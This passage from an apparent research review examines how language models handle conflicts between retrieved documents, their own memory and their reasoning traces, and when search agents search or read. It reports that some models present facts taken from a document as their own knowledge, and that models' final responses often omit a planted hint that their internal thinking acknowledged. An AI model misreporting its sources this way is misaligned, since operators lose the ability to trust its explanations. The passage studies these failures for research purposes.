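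Much of this evidence is old. Zhou and colleagues tested contradicting examples on models from 2022 and 2023, and the newest models in Park and colleagues' experiments date from 2024. No published study appears to have tested either kind of example on a leading commercial model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may need fewer examples to identify the task, but it is unknown whether true examples still make them more likely to answer from memory.

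### Examples that show a search

An example can show a search agent when to search as well as how to answer. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.2 to generate three examples in which a model reasons about what it needs to know, sends a search query, reads the results and then answers. They put these examples in the prompt when they began training Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, and removed them in stages as training continued.

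The number of examples at each stage greatly affected accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 75.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly when it trained with three examples, then two, then none. When the researchers added a stage with one example before removing them all, accuracy was only 20.8%. That version finished more than 80% of questions within two rounds of searching, and the researchers concluded that the extra stage had taught it to stop too early.

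These results come from training, so they don't show how the same examples would affect a model whose weights stay fixed. The reward also included a small penalty for answering without a search, so the examples weren't the only thing encouraging the model to use the tool.

### How the document words its claim

The documents discussed so far state their claims plainly, but real documents hedge, cite sources and report other people's views. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) tests how such differences affect whether models follow the context by expressing each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways.

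After each claim, the researchers asked two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" A model counted as following the claim only if it answered no to the true capital and yes to the false one. They excluded facts that a model got wrong without the claim. The analysis covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

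The researchers ranked the 19 phrasings for each model and checked which ones ranked significantly higher or lower than expected by chance. The table lists some that did.

| Phrasing | Example | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | Higher |
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Cited authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | Higher |
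| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | Higher |
| Weak certainty | "The capital of France might be London." | Lower |
| Question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Lower |
| Reported belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Lower |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." | Lower |

Formal wording and emotional appeals also ranked higher. Expressions of strong certainty, such as "definitely", are not among the phrasings with a significant effect, so hedging seems to weaken a claim more than insistence strengthens it.

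Some of these differences are sensible. The counterfactual doesn't assert that London is the capital, and a reader should give less weight to "might be". The effect of a cited authority is more worrying, because anyone who plants a false page can attribute it to a respected source.

The low rank of reported beliefs seems to conflict with the success of the Bob prompt. The results probably differ because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Du and colleagues asked whether London is the capital, which a model can answer correctly while accepting that the brother believes otherwise. Zhou and colleagues asked what Bob thinks. An operator who wraps documents in "Bob said" but leaves the user's question unchanged might therefore reduce the documents' influence instead of increasing it.

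All of these claims were single false sentences without a retrieved page around them. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a single false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 of their models followed it more often, by a median of 19 points. Repeating the sentence once raised context-following in the Pythia models to 85–97%, so repetition may explain part of the effect that Xie and colleagues found with newly written passages.

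### Base and instruction-tuned models

Du and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Most base models followed the false claims at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. For several, the gap was widest when the claims varied in certainty. The main exception was Qwen3 8B, whose instruction-tuned version followed the claims 18.1 points more often.

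Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of further training depends on the model family. It reduced the rate at which Qwen3 models gave the memorised answer by an average of 12.7 points. In Ministral 3, the instruction-tuned versions gave it 20.9 points more often than the base models, while the versions trained for reasoning gave it 5.0 points less often. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely between subjects. On questions about who wrote a book, the rate fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3 8B and rose by 61.6 points in Ministral 3 8B Instruct.

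These tests also used raw text instead of a chat format, so the effects may be larger or smaller in a deployed assistant. Still, the Qwen3 results match the exception Du and colleagues found and make it unlikely that instruction tuning has one general effect on context-following.

The effect of model size is also inconsistent. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed the false claims less often, while instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them at a similarly high rate at every size. In the older GPT-3 family, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models more often gave up answers learned in training.

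## Step-by-step reasoning before the answer

The methods described so far change the text an operator gives the model. A model can also add text of its own, called a reasoning trace, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this chain-of-thought. Some models write a trace only when the prompt asks them to think step by step. Others do so by default, often in a thinking block that the user doesn't see.

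A reasoning trace could help a model use a document, because the model can copy out the relevant sentence and work from it. It could also do harm, because any conclusion the model writes down becomes part of the text it answers from, alongside the document.

### Changing the evidence after the model has reasoned

Suppose the company's assistant has read an old handbook page and its reasoning trace ends with "so she gets 12 weeks". Before it answers, a second search returns the current page, which gives 16 weeks. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested whether a model in this situation follows its trace or the new page.

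The researchers used HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. For each question, they took the original supporting paragraphs and made an edited version by substituting entities. They kept a question only if a checking model gave the right answer for each version. The model under test then wrote one reasoning trace from each version and answered the question with each of the four combinations of evidence and trace.

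One HotpotQA question asked for a fact that depended on the birthplace of Jimmy Fallon, the American television host, and the edited version changed that birthplace. The four combinations were:

| Evidence when answering | Trace written from | Answer that fits the evidence | Answer that fits the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | Original |
| Edited | Edited | Substitute | Substitute |
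| Original | Edited | Original | Substitute |
| Edited | Original | Substitute | Original |

When evidence and trace agree, the test measures ordinary accuracy. When they disagree, the answer reveals which one the model followed.

The researchers collected the answers in two ways. In the first, continuation, the system puts the stored trace after the evidence, in the model's thinking block, as if the model had just written it. It then closes the block and has the model answer. The second, a separate answer call, is a new request with thinking turned off, whose message contains the question, the trace and then the evidence. Neither method lets the model reason further.

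In the Fallon example, Gemma4-E4B, a small open model from Google, received the original evidence with the reasoning trace it had written from the edited version. It repeated the substitute answer when continuing from that trace, but gave the original answer when it received the same trace and evidence in a separate call.

The next table shows how often three models gave the answer that matched the evidence when the evidence and trace disagreed. The middle column of figures is from a variant of the separate call in which the trace comes after the evidence.

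| Questions | Model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | gpt-oss-20b | 24.0 | 70.8 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma4-E4B | 13.6 | 37.8 | 74.2 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 28.8 | 60.1 |
| MuSiQue | gpt-oss-20b | 11.8 | 41.8 | 62.1 |
| MuSiQue | Gemma4-E4B | 9.5 | 22.9 | 59.5 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B | 10.7 | 13.5 | 40.7 |

Moving from continuation to the standard separate call raised the rate of following the evidence by 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. In continuation, the three models repeated the old trace's conclusion in 69–83% of conflicts. A larger model helped only a little. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate in continuation on HotpotQA rose from 8.7% with 4 billion parameters to 21.4% with 32 billion.

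Memory can't explain most of this, because the models also repeated false conclusions. In continuation on HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b gave the substitute answer 61.7% of the time when the trace contained the substitute and the evidence contained the real answer. When the two answers were swapped, it followed the trace 77.1% of the time. Memory may account for the difference, although some edited passages may also have kept clues to the real answer. A model can therefore ignore a document in favour of what it has just written, even when what it learned in training supports the document.

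Memory seemed to matter more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model that the researchers tested only with separate calls. Across 149 questions, it followed the evidence 77.9% of the time when the evidence was real and the trace was false, but only 38.9% when the evidence was edited and the trace was real.

When the trace and the evidence agreed, using a separate call instead of continuation lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, and raised it for Qwen3-14B. The benefit of a separate call shrank when the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs to the evidence. On MuSiQue, the share of conflicts in which gpt-oss-20b followed the evidence fell from 62.1% to 41.3%.

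### Why deleting the trace doesn't reveal the problem

A common way to test how much a model depends on its reasoning is to delete the trace and measure the drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues did this on the same questions, using evidence and traces that agreed. On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b lost 4.7 points both in continuation and with a separate call. For every model and question set, the two losses differed by less than 5 points.

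A developer who ran only this test would conclude that the two set-ups use the trace equally and miss that one follows new evidence far more often. The test measures how much the trace helps when it is right, but an operator also needs to know what happens when the trace is out of date.

### The order of the trace and the evidence

The two set-ups differ in the order of the text, where the trace sits and how the instruction is worded. To measure the effect of order, the researchers moved the trace to the end of the separate call and changed nothing else. For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, this removed 60–91% of the separate call's advantage over continuation. On HotpotQA, for example, it removed 36.4 points of the 60.6-point gap for Gemma4-E4B.

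The order mattered less for gpt-oss-20b, which lost 7.2 points on HotpotQA and 20.3 on MuSiQue. Most of its gap must come from the thinking block, the instruction or both. The researchers changed those two together, so their effects can't be separated.

When the researchers labelled the trace in the separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning, the models followed the evidence slightly more often, by 3 to 8 points. This suggests that models don't trust a trace more when they are told it is their own.

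The advantage of coming last seems to conflict with the results of Wang and colleagues, whose models chose a false statement far more often when it came before the correct one. Those models compared two statements of the same kind, while the models here compared raw evidence with a finished conclusion. A model may only need to copy a conclusion placed just before the answer, which would give the conclusion an advantage over a plain statement.

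### What the model takes from its trace

If the model mostly copies the conclusion, the steps that led to it should matter less. Li and colleagues tested this by giving two Qwen3 models different parts of their own traces along with the full evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Text supplied with the evidence | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
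|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Last line only | 46.0 | 52.2 | 30.0 | 34.7 |
| Everything except the last line | 42.1 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 32.2 |
| No trace | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Copied supporting sentences | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |

The last line of the reasoning trace alone helped nearly as much as the whole trace. Without that line, the rest of the trace gave the 4-billion-parameter model almost no benefit on HotpotQA. The 14-billion-parameter model kept much of the benefit even without the last line, probably because earlier lines often contain the answer too.

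Sentences copied from the supporting paragraphs worked about as well as the trace, and better on MuSiQue. The researchers chose these sentences using the datasets' labels, which a working system wouldn't have. The result still suggests that much of a trace's value here comes from putting the needed facts close to the answer.

The models also copied wrong conclusions. When the researchers replaced the right answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 40–64% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model and question set. In 28–42% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer, although the full evidence was still in the prompt.

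### Evidence before the reasoning and after it

Because the answer depends heavily on the conclusion of the model's reasoning, better evidence helps more if the model receives it before reasoning. In one comparison, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of MuSiQue questions correctly when it reasoned and answered with both relevant and irrelevant paragraphs. Removing the irrelevant paragraphs raised accuracy to 39.5% when done after the model had reasoned, and to 47.0% when done before.

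The difference was larger when the first search had failed. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b reason over only irrelevant paragraphs, then selected 1,578 HotpotQA questions that it got wrong in both set-ups. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each remedy corrected.

| Remedy | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old trace and supply the right evidence | 4.1 | 32.4 |
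| Write a new trace from the right evidence | 49.8 | 49.7 |

When the model continued from its old reasoning trace, retrieving the right page barely helped. An operator who sees the right page in the prompt and a wrong answer below it might blame the model's memory, but the cause is a conclusion the model reached before it received the page. Once the model wrote a new trace, how it gave its answer no longer mattered.

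### Telling the model to check, or having it reason again

An operator might try to solve this by telling the model to check its reasoning. Li and colleagues told the model that the reasoning might be outdated, and that it should check each step against the evidence and answer from the evidence if the two disagreed. In another version, they had the model reason again from the current evidence and gave it the old trace as notes that might be outdated or wrong. The table shows how Qwen3-14B responded when the evidence and the trace disagreed.

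| Method | HotpotQA, followed evidence | HotpotQA, followed trace | MuSiQue, followed evidence | MuSiQue, followed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 14.1 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 79.8 |
| Continuation with the instruction to check | 12.9 | 73.6 | 9.8 | 80.4 |
| Separate call | 60.1 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 52.3 |
| New reasoning | 86.6 | 4.4 | 80.8 | 10.9 |

The instruction made no useful difference, probably because it gave the model no opportunity to check anything. The instruction sat near the top of the prompt, the old trace came at the end, and the model had to answer immediately after it. The reply was only four or five tokens long, too short for a check that requires several steps.

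The new round of reasoning gave the model that opportunity. On HotpotQA it followed the evidence almost as often as a model that had never seen the old trace (90.2%). The method also placed the old notes before the evidence, which would have helped by itself, but this order can't account for the whole improvement because the separate call used it too and reached only 60.1%. The new round of reasoning roughly doubled the generated text, from 77 tokens per answer to 145.

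These results come from deliberately changed passages and from traces that state their answer explicitly. The traces were short, averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B. Many deployed models keep reasoning after a new document arrives, so they are closer to the last row of the table than to the first. The risk is greatest in systems that store and reuse a trace, or that require an answer immediately after the final search.

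### Listing the model's beliefs first

*FaithfulRAG* has the model set out what it believes before reading the passage closely, instead of leaving it to reason freely. In one example, the question is what effect is most likely when a meteorite makes a planet rotate faster. In reality the planet's days become shorter, but the passage describes a planet called Tranus-4 whose gravity became stronger.

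The model first lists the knowledge the question requires, such as the conservation of angular momentum. It expands the list into a background text of about 100 words, then breaks that text into short factual statements. None of these steps uses the passage.

The system then cuts the passage into small pieces and selects the five closest in meaning to the model's statements, using the same kind of comparison as a search step. The model tries to answer from these pieces and turns to the full passage if they aren't enough. In the example, the selected text was about rotation speed and gravity, and the model gave the passage's answer, stronger gravity.

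The model's statements serve only to find the parts of the passage on the same topics, and they do not appear in the final prompt. Leaving them out may be an advantage, since Cao and colleagues found that a model seemed to gain less from documents when its draft answer stayed in the prompt.

The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. FaithEval, MuSiQue and SQuAD used passages that contradicted real-world facts, and an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the passage. RealtimeQA is a set of news questions, some with irrelevant passages.

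| Method | FaithEval | RealtimeQA | MuSiQue | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage alone | 63.3 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning alone | 70.2 | 64.6 | 52.7 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| Selected pieces placed before the passage | 50.3 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 59.8 |
| Full method without step-by-step reasoning | 82.1 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 79.8 |
| Full method | 79.8 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 86.3 | 81.9 |

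Most of the gain remained without step-by-step reasoning. Placing the selected pieces in front of the passage without further guidance lowered accuracy. The method seems to work because it combines selecting the pieces with an instruction to answer from them first.

It also reduced errors from relying on memory without a large increase in misreading. On MuSiQue, memory errors fell from 13.6% to 7.4%, while misreadings rose from 5.2% to 6.0%. On SQuAD, both types of error fell. With unedited passages, which agreed with the facts, accuracy rose by 1.3 points on MuSiQue and 1.4 on SQuAD.

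The benefit varied with the model. On SQuAD, accuracy for the newer and smaller Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 79.2% to 79.8%, and on RealtimeQA it fell from 80.5% to 79.6%. The method also requires three extra rounds of writing before the model answers. Because the method makes the model follow passages that contradict the facts, it suits a collection the operator trusts, such as the staff handbook, better than the open web.

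### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

*FaithfulRAG* reports that step-by-step reasoning alone scored 17.1 points below the full method, and suggests that reasoning makes a model less likely to rely on a passage that contradicts it. Compared with just giving the model the passage, however, the average loss was only about 2 points. Results varied by dataset, with a gain of 6.9 points on FaithEval and a loss of 15.1 on MuSiQue.

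Results from other experiments are also mixed. Sun and colleagues found that asking for a written rationale made models rely more on the supplied passage. This improved performance on tasks that required the passage's answer and reduced it on tasks that required the model's own knowledge. Repeating the passage in the prompt had the same effect.

In Canedo's knowledge-graph experiments, prompting six models to "think step by step, follow connections one hop at a time" slightly lowered accuracy. F1 fell by 0.020 on two-hop, 0.043 on three-hop and 0.031 on four-hop questions.

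Canedo concluded that the instruction compounded errors, but the differences are small and he gives no margin of error. As in his other comparisons, the harder questions were few and came from a different dataset, so the figures can't show that reasoning does more harm on longer questions. An earlier trial with two models had suggested a gain on two-hop questions, but it disappeared when he tested all six. Some of the models, including GPT-5, normally reason before answering, so the instruction may have changed little for them.

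He also tried splitting each question into steps outside the model. At each step, the model received only the correct facts for that step and its answer to the previous one. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model received all the facts at once. Canedo attributes the drop to the model no longer seeing the whole problem. An early mistake may also have carried over into later steps, as the wrong conclusions did in the traces that Li and colleagues edited.

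Questions that require a model to combine a new premise with its own knowledge are harder still. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would be if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

Their main test used yes-or-no questions about causes. For example, the prompt gave the premise that excessive rain causes deserts to expand, then asked whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. Guessing would score 50%. The table gives approximate accuracy for GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and for GPT-5 in its thinking mode.

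| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with what the model knows | Rain causes flooding | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables | 60–75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Rain causes deserts to expand | Near 50% |

Asking a model to reason did not solve the problem when the premise contradicted common knowledge, and neither did using a model trained to reason. GPT-5 scored almost perfectly with irrelevant premises, so it could reason about causes well enough when nothing conflicted.

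The wording of the questions may have made the models look worse than they are. The prompt asked whether one event "logically" causes another without saying that the premise should override reality. A model that answers no to the cactus question may be giving a sensible reply about the real world. The direct prompt also included a sentence encouraging the model to extrapolate beyond the given context, which the step-by-step prompt omitted. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

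The results may be mixed because reasoning strengthens the influence of whatever the model writes down on its answer. When a passage states its conclusion in full, as the FaithEval passage about Tranus-4 does, the model can copy that conclusion into its trace, which brings the passage's facts closer to the answer. This explanation would also account for why repeating a passage had the same effect as a rationale in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

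When the passage supplies only part of what the question needs, the model has to fill the gaps from memory, and its trace may then contain the facts that the passage was meant to replace. MuSiQue questions and Yamin's premises both leave such gaps. No experiment here varied only the size of the gap, so this account remains a hypothesis.

If so, reasoning should help the parental leave assistant with "How many weeks do I get?", which the handbook answers directly. Reasoning would be riskier for "Can I be on leave until the school holidays?", because the model must combine the new rule with dates and other terms that it may take from the old one.

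### Whether the reasoning shows which source the model used

Operators also read traces to find out why a model gave an answer. If the trace reliably showed whether the model had relied on the document or on memory, operators could easily tell when it had ignored the document.

In May 2026, Jeripity Venkata tested eight models on 200 questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document giving a wrong answer. The models had to reason step by step, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answer. When the prompt told them to use only the document, they gave its answer 97.8% of the time on average and never returned to the correct one. This shows that reasoning need not lead a model back to its memory when the instruction is clear and the document is a short statement. But the experiment had no version without reasoning, so it can't show that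 reasoning caused the result.

To study the reasoning itself, he compared two other prompts on the obscure questions. One used the conversation format from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, where the model's own answer comes first and the user then mentions a source that disagrees. The other told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document with one prompt and rejected it with the other.

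Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, received a document that called Tsutomu Seki a politician. In both of its traces, Claude described him as a Japanese amateur astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught the guitar. In one, it added that there might be another Tsutomu Seki in politics and accepted the document's answer. In the other, it wrote that the claim did not match what it knew and rejected the document's answer. It rated its confidence at 4 both times.

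A program scored how similar the two traces were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Pairs of traces averaged 0.784 when they led to opposite answers, 0.817 when they led to the same answer, and 0.140 when they were about different questions. Most of each trace was therefore a summary of what the model knew about the subject, and this summary hardly changed with the answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer.

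The similarity score probably makes the traces look less informative than they are. Two texts about the same astronomer will score highly even if one accepts a claim and the other denies it. Before comparing the traces, the program also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", from which a reader could tell which source the model was using. In the Seki example, a reader could see what Claude had decided, but not why the same facts led to opposite decisions.

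The sample is also small. The 71 cases come from eight models, with only 3 from DeepSeek R1 and 6 from Llama 4 Maverick. Jeripity Venkata also left out every response that gave neither the document's answer nor the correct one, including hedged answers. That removed about a fifth of all responses, and between 22% and 51% of the responses to obscure questions in the conversation, depending on the model. The 71 cases are 19.6% of the pairs he could compare, which implies about 360 usable pairs out of a possible 800.

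Responses sometimes presented information from the document as the model's own knowledge. Among 2,263 responses that followed the document, a program flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's responses and between 3.6% and 6.2% of the other models', though about 40% of the flags were false alarms. In one correctly flagged response, Llama wrote that it had found a village called The Hague in Douglas County, Nebraska. No such village exists, and the document was the only source for the claim. Abbas and colleagues found the reverse problem, in which responses cited a document for facts that came from the model's memory.

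The confidence ratings were somewhat more useful. On obscure questions in the conversation, the average rating was about 3.0 when a model followed the document, 4.4 when it kept the correct answer and 3.7 when it gave neither answer. Claude's ratings were less reliable because, when prompted to use its own knowledge, it often followed the document anyway and rated its confidence highly. Every model gave its rating after writing its reasoning, so the rating may partly reflect that reasoning.

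Some models also produce internal thinking, which may reveal more than the separate explanation they give the user. In the three such models that Jeripity Venkata tested, the internal thinking behind opposite answers was less similar (0.709) than the explanations were (0.787). Gemini accounted for most of this difference, and Claude showed none in its 7 cases. He also cites an experiment in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged a planted hint 87.5% of the time in their internal thinking but only 28.6% of the time in their final responses. An operator who can read only the final response may therefore miss a reason that appears in the internal thinking.

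## Agents that do not search, or search and do not read

In the reasoning experiments above, the researchers gave the model the document. A search agent controls its own search, so it may never receive the document.

### How a model calls a search tool

A company that gives its assistant a search tool sends the model a short definition with the tool's name, a description and the inputs it takes, such as a query. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that this definition goes into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions. The model then writes either an answer or a request in a fixed format, such as a search for "parental leave". If the model requests a search, the company's software runs it and sends back the results, and the model again writes either an answer or another request.

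The decision to search is therefore part of the text the model generates, so the prompt can affect it. In a forum thread, *Question about the "auto" keyword for function calling*, a developer asked what triggers a call and whether it depends on the tool's name and description. Another user replied only that the model picks which function to call, if any. OpenAI says in its overview of tools that the model decides based on the prompt, and will typically search if the question asks for information from after its training.

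Developers can override the model's choice. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes settings for Claude that closely match OpenAI's.

| Effect | OpenAI's setting | Anthropic's setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to call a tool | auto | auto |
| The model must call at least one tool | required | any |
| The model must call a particular tool | forced function | tool |
| The model can't call a tool | none | none |

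Developers can't always force a model to call a tool. According to a version of Anthropic's guide that names Opus 4.8 as the latest Opus model, forced calls aren't allowed while Claude's thinking is on. Claude Mythos Preview rejects all forced calls, and Anthropic recommends asking for the tool in the prompt instead. OpenAI still offers an older search model that always searches the web before it answers, but in OpenAI's newer interface the model decides by default whether to search.

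Forcing a search guarantees that the model sends a query, but the query may be poor and the model may still ignore the results. It also adds delay and cost to messages that need no search, such as "thank you".

### Tool descriptions and system prompts

OpenAI recommends using the system prompt to explain when to use each tool and when not to. It also suggests adding examples to fix recurring failures, but warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. Anthropic similarly recommends explaining in each tool's description when to use it. Neither company's guide includes measurements of the effect of this advice.

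A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook* tells Claude to answer what it can from existing knowledge and to search only when it can't answer confidently. This is meant to restrain Claude, which can call tools too readily. The instruction may suit a general chatbot, but an assistant for a staff handbook needs the opposite. If the model confidently recalls an old rule of 12 weeks' parental leave, the sample prompt lets it answer without looking up the new one.

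In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 14% of the prompts, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 58%, Grok 4.3 on 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%.

The researchers copied the search instructions from one OpenAI model's system prompt into another's to test how much the operator's instructions affect search frequency. The table shows how many of the 1,000 prompts led to a search.

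| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

GPT-5.3-chat's instructions made o4-mini search about a quarter less often, but still far more than GPT-5.3-chat did under any instructions, so the choice of model mattered more than the wording. People had extracted the instructions from the products and posted them online, so the copies may not be exact. The instructions were also meant for general chat, and an instruction to search on every question might have had a much larger effect.

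Searching more often did not always produce better answers. A language model rated the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. On prompts where a model had chosen to search, switching search off lowered the average rating from 3.50 to 2.81 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.81 to 3.30 for Grok and from 3.13 to 2.50 for DeepSeek. Claude's average rose from 3.29 to 3.41, perhaps because Claude had searched on many prompts it could already answer.

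Answers received higher ratings on prompts where the model chose not to search. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when memory is enough. However, they did not make the models search on those prompts, so searching might have improved these answers too. The prompts may also have been easier.

### Searching too little and too much

A question's wording also affects whether a model searches. Pathirage and Srijomkwan split their questions about recent news by whether they contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "latest". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. They made this split after the experiment, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The pattern could still matter for questions such as "How many weeks of parental leave do I get?", which contains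 no time cue although its answer can change.

Searching too little can reduce accuracy. When Mistral Small did search, it answered 38 of 39 questions correctly. *SciExplore* (2026) reports that on scientific research tasks, systems that searched more were more accurate. GPT-5.1-search averaged fewer than two searches per question and had a low success rate. The systems also differed in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that extra searches alone would have helped.

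Search can also make a model less likely to say that a question has no definite answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half had no definite answer. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the others, averaging the nine models' scores gives an abstention rate of 53.6% without search and 47.7% with it. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The other eight models' rates fell by about 2.5 points on average.

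The researchers also measured the cost of each correct response, counting an appropriate refusal as correct. They calculated the cost of a question as

cost = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

A model that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches once therefore uses the equivalent of 200 + 500 + 500 = 1,200 written tokens. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high almost tripled this total per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

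Training can encourage needless searching. *SAAS* (2026) reports that agents trained with a reward based only on the outcome searched on every question they could have answered from memory. The paper's training method reduced that share to 60.6%. For the leave assistant, though, a needless search only adds a short delay, while skipping a necessary one could give an employee the wrong number of weeks.

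### Searching when the model is likely to be wrong

Adaptive retrieval tries to avoid both errors by searching only when the model seems to need help. One method uses the model's confidence in a draft answer, and searches if the probability the model gives that answer is below a threshold.

Another way is to search when the question concerns a rare entity, such as one with few Wikipedia page views. The results of *When Not to Trust Language Models* support this approach. But Jeripity Venkata's results for obscure entities showed that the two signals don't always match.

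A confidence rule amounts to searching when

r − p > c

where p is the chance that the model's memory is right, r is the chance of a right answer after searching, and c is the smallest improvement worth the cost of a search. Suppose r is 0.90 and c is 0.05. If the model is 95% confident that parental leave is 12 weeks, r − p is −0.05, so the system doesn't search. But if the company has changed the rule since the model's training, the true value of p is close to 0, and a search would have improved the chance of a right answer by about 0.90.

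How confident a model is in a fact, or how well known the fact is, does not show whether it has changed. An operator who knows which facts change, such as prices and leave rules, can require the model to search on those subjects even when it is confident.

### Searching without opening a passage

An agent that searches may still answer without reading what it found. Roh and Han studied this using 12,000 runs in which an agent could take three actions:

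- **Search** takes a query and returns five passages, showing a short snippet of each.
- **Read** opens one of those passages in full.
- **Answer** ends the run.

The questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which all require facts from several passages. The researchers ran 1,000 questions from each set under four conditions: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini with medium effort, and GPT-5 mini with minimal effort and a rule that makes it read.

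The original prompt already told the agent to read at least one passage before answering, unless a snippet contained the exact answer. At minimal effort, GPT-5 mini still answered without reading any passage on 21.8% of the HotpotQA questions, 26.4% of the 2Wiki questions and 65.5% of the MuSiQue questions.

A zero-read answer may come from a search snippet rather than from memory. Roh and Han examined 980 wrong zero-read answers from the conditions without the rule. Of these, 23.7% named something from the first 300 characters of a retrieved passage, and 58.5% named something that didn't appear there. Another 5.1% came from runs with no search at all, and the rest contained no name to check.

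When the researchers counted the whole passage instead, the first figure rose from 23.7% to 60.3%. The agent's snippets were the sentences most relevant to its query, which could come from anywhere in the passage, so it is unclear how many answers came from snippets. The agent probably guessed many of the others or recalled them from memory.

### Errors before and after reading

To separate failures to read from other errors, Roh and Han put each wrong answer into the first of these groups that fitted:

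1. **Discipline failure.** The agent read nothing, found its answer only in a snippet, or read passages that mentioned fewer than 80% of the names in the question.
2. **Post-gold-read failure.** The agent read at least one passage with supporting evidence but still answered wrongly.
3. **Retrieval failure.** No search result contained the supporting evidence.
4. **Ambiguous.** None of the other groups fitted.

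A run can show more than one fault, so they also checked the first two separately. Of 3,807 wrong answers, 46.5% showed only a discipline failure, 21.4% only a post-gold-read failure, 11.2% both and 20.9% neither. They concluded that failing to read and failing after reading are largely separate problems.

These totals understate how often agents failed after reading. The MuSiQue data did not identify the supporting passages, so none of its wrong answers could count as post-gold-read failures. The reported accuracy figures imply that 2,085 of the 3,807 wrong answers were on MuSiQue. On the other two datasets, about 72% of the wrong answers therefore came after the agent had read a supporting passage, and about a quarter showed both faults.

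Making agents read could therefore fix only some of the errors. These questions also need more than one passage, so some agents that had read supporting evidence may still have missed a passage they needed.

### Rejecting an answer until the agent reads

Roh and Han tested READ-GATE, a rule that rejects any answer from an agent that has opened no passage. The software sends the agent an instruction to read a promising passage first, and the run continues. The model and the search system stay the same.

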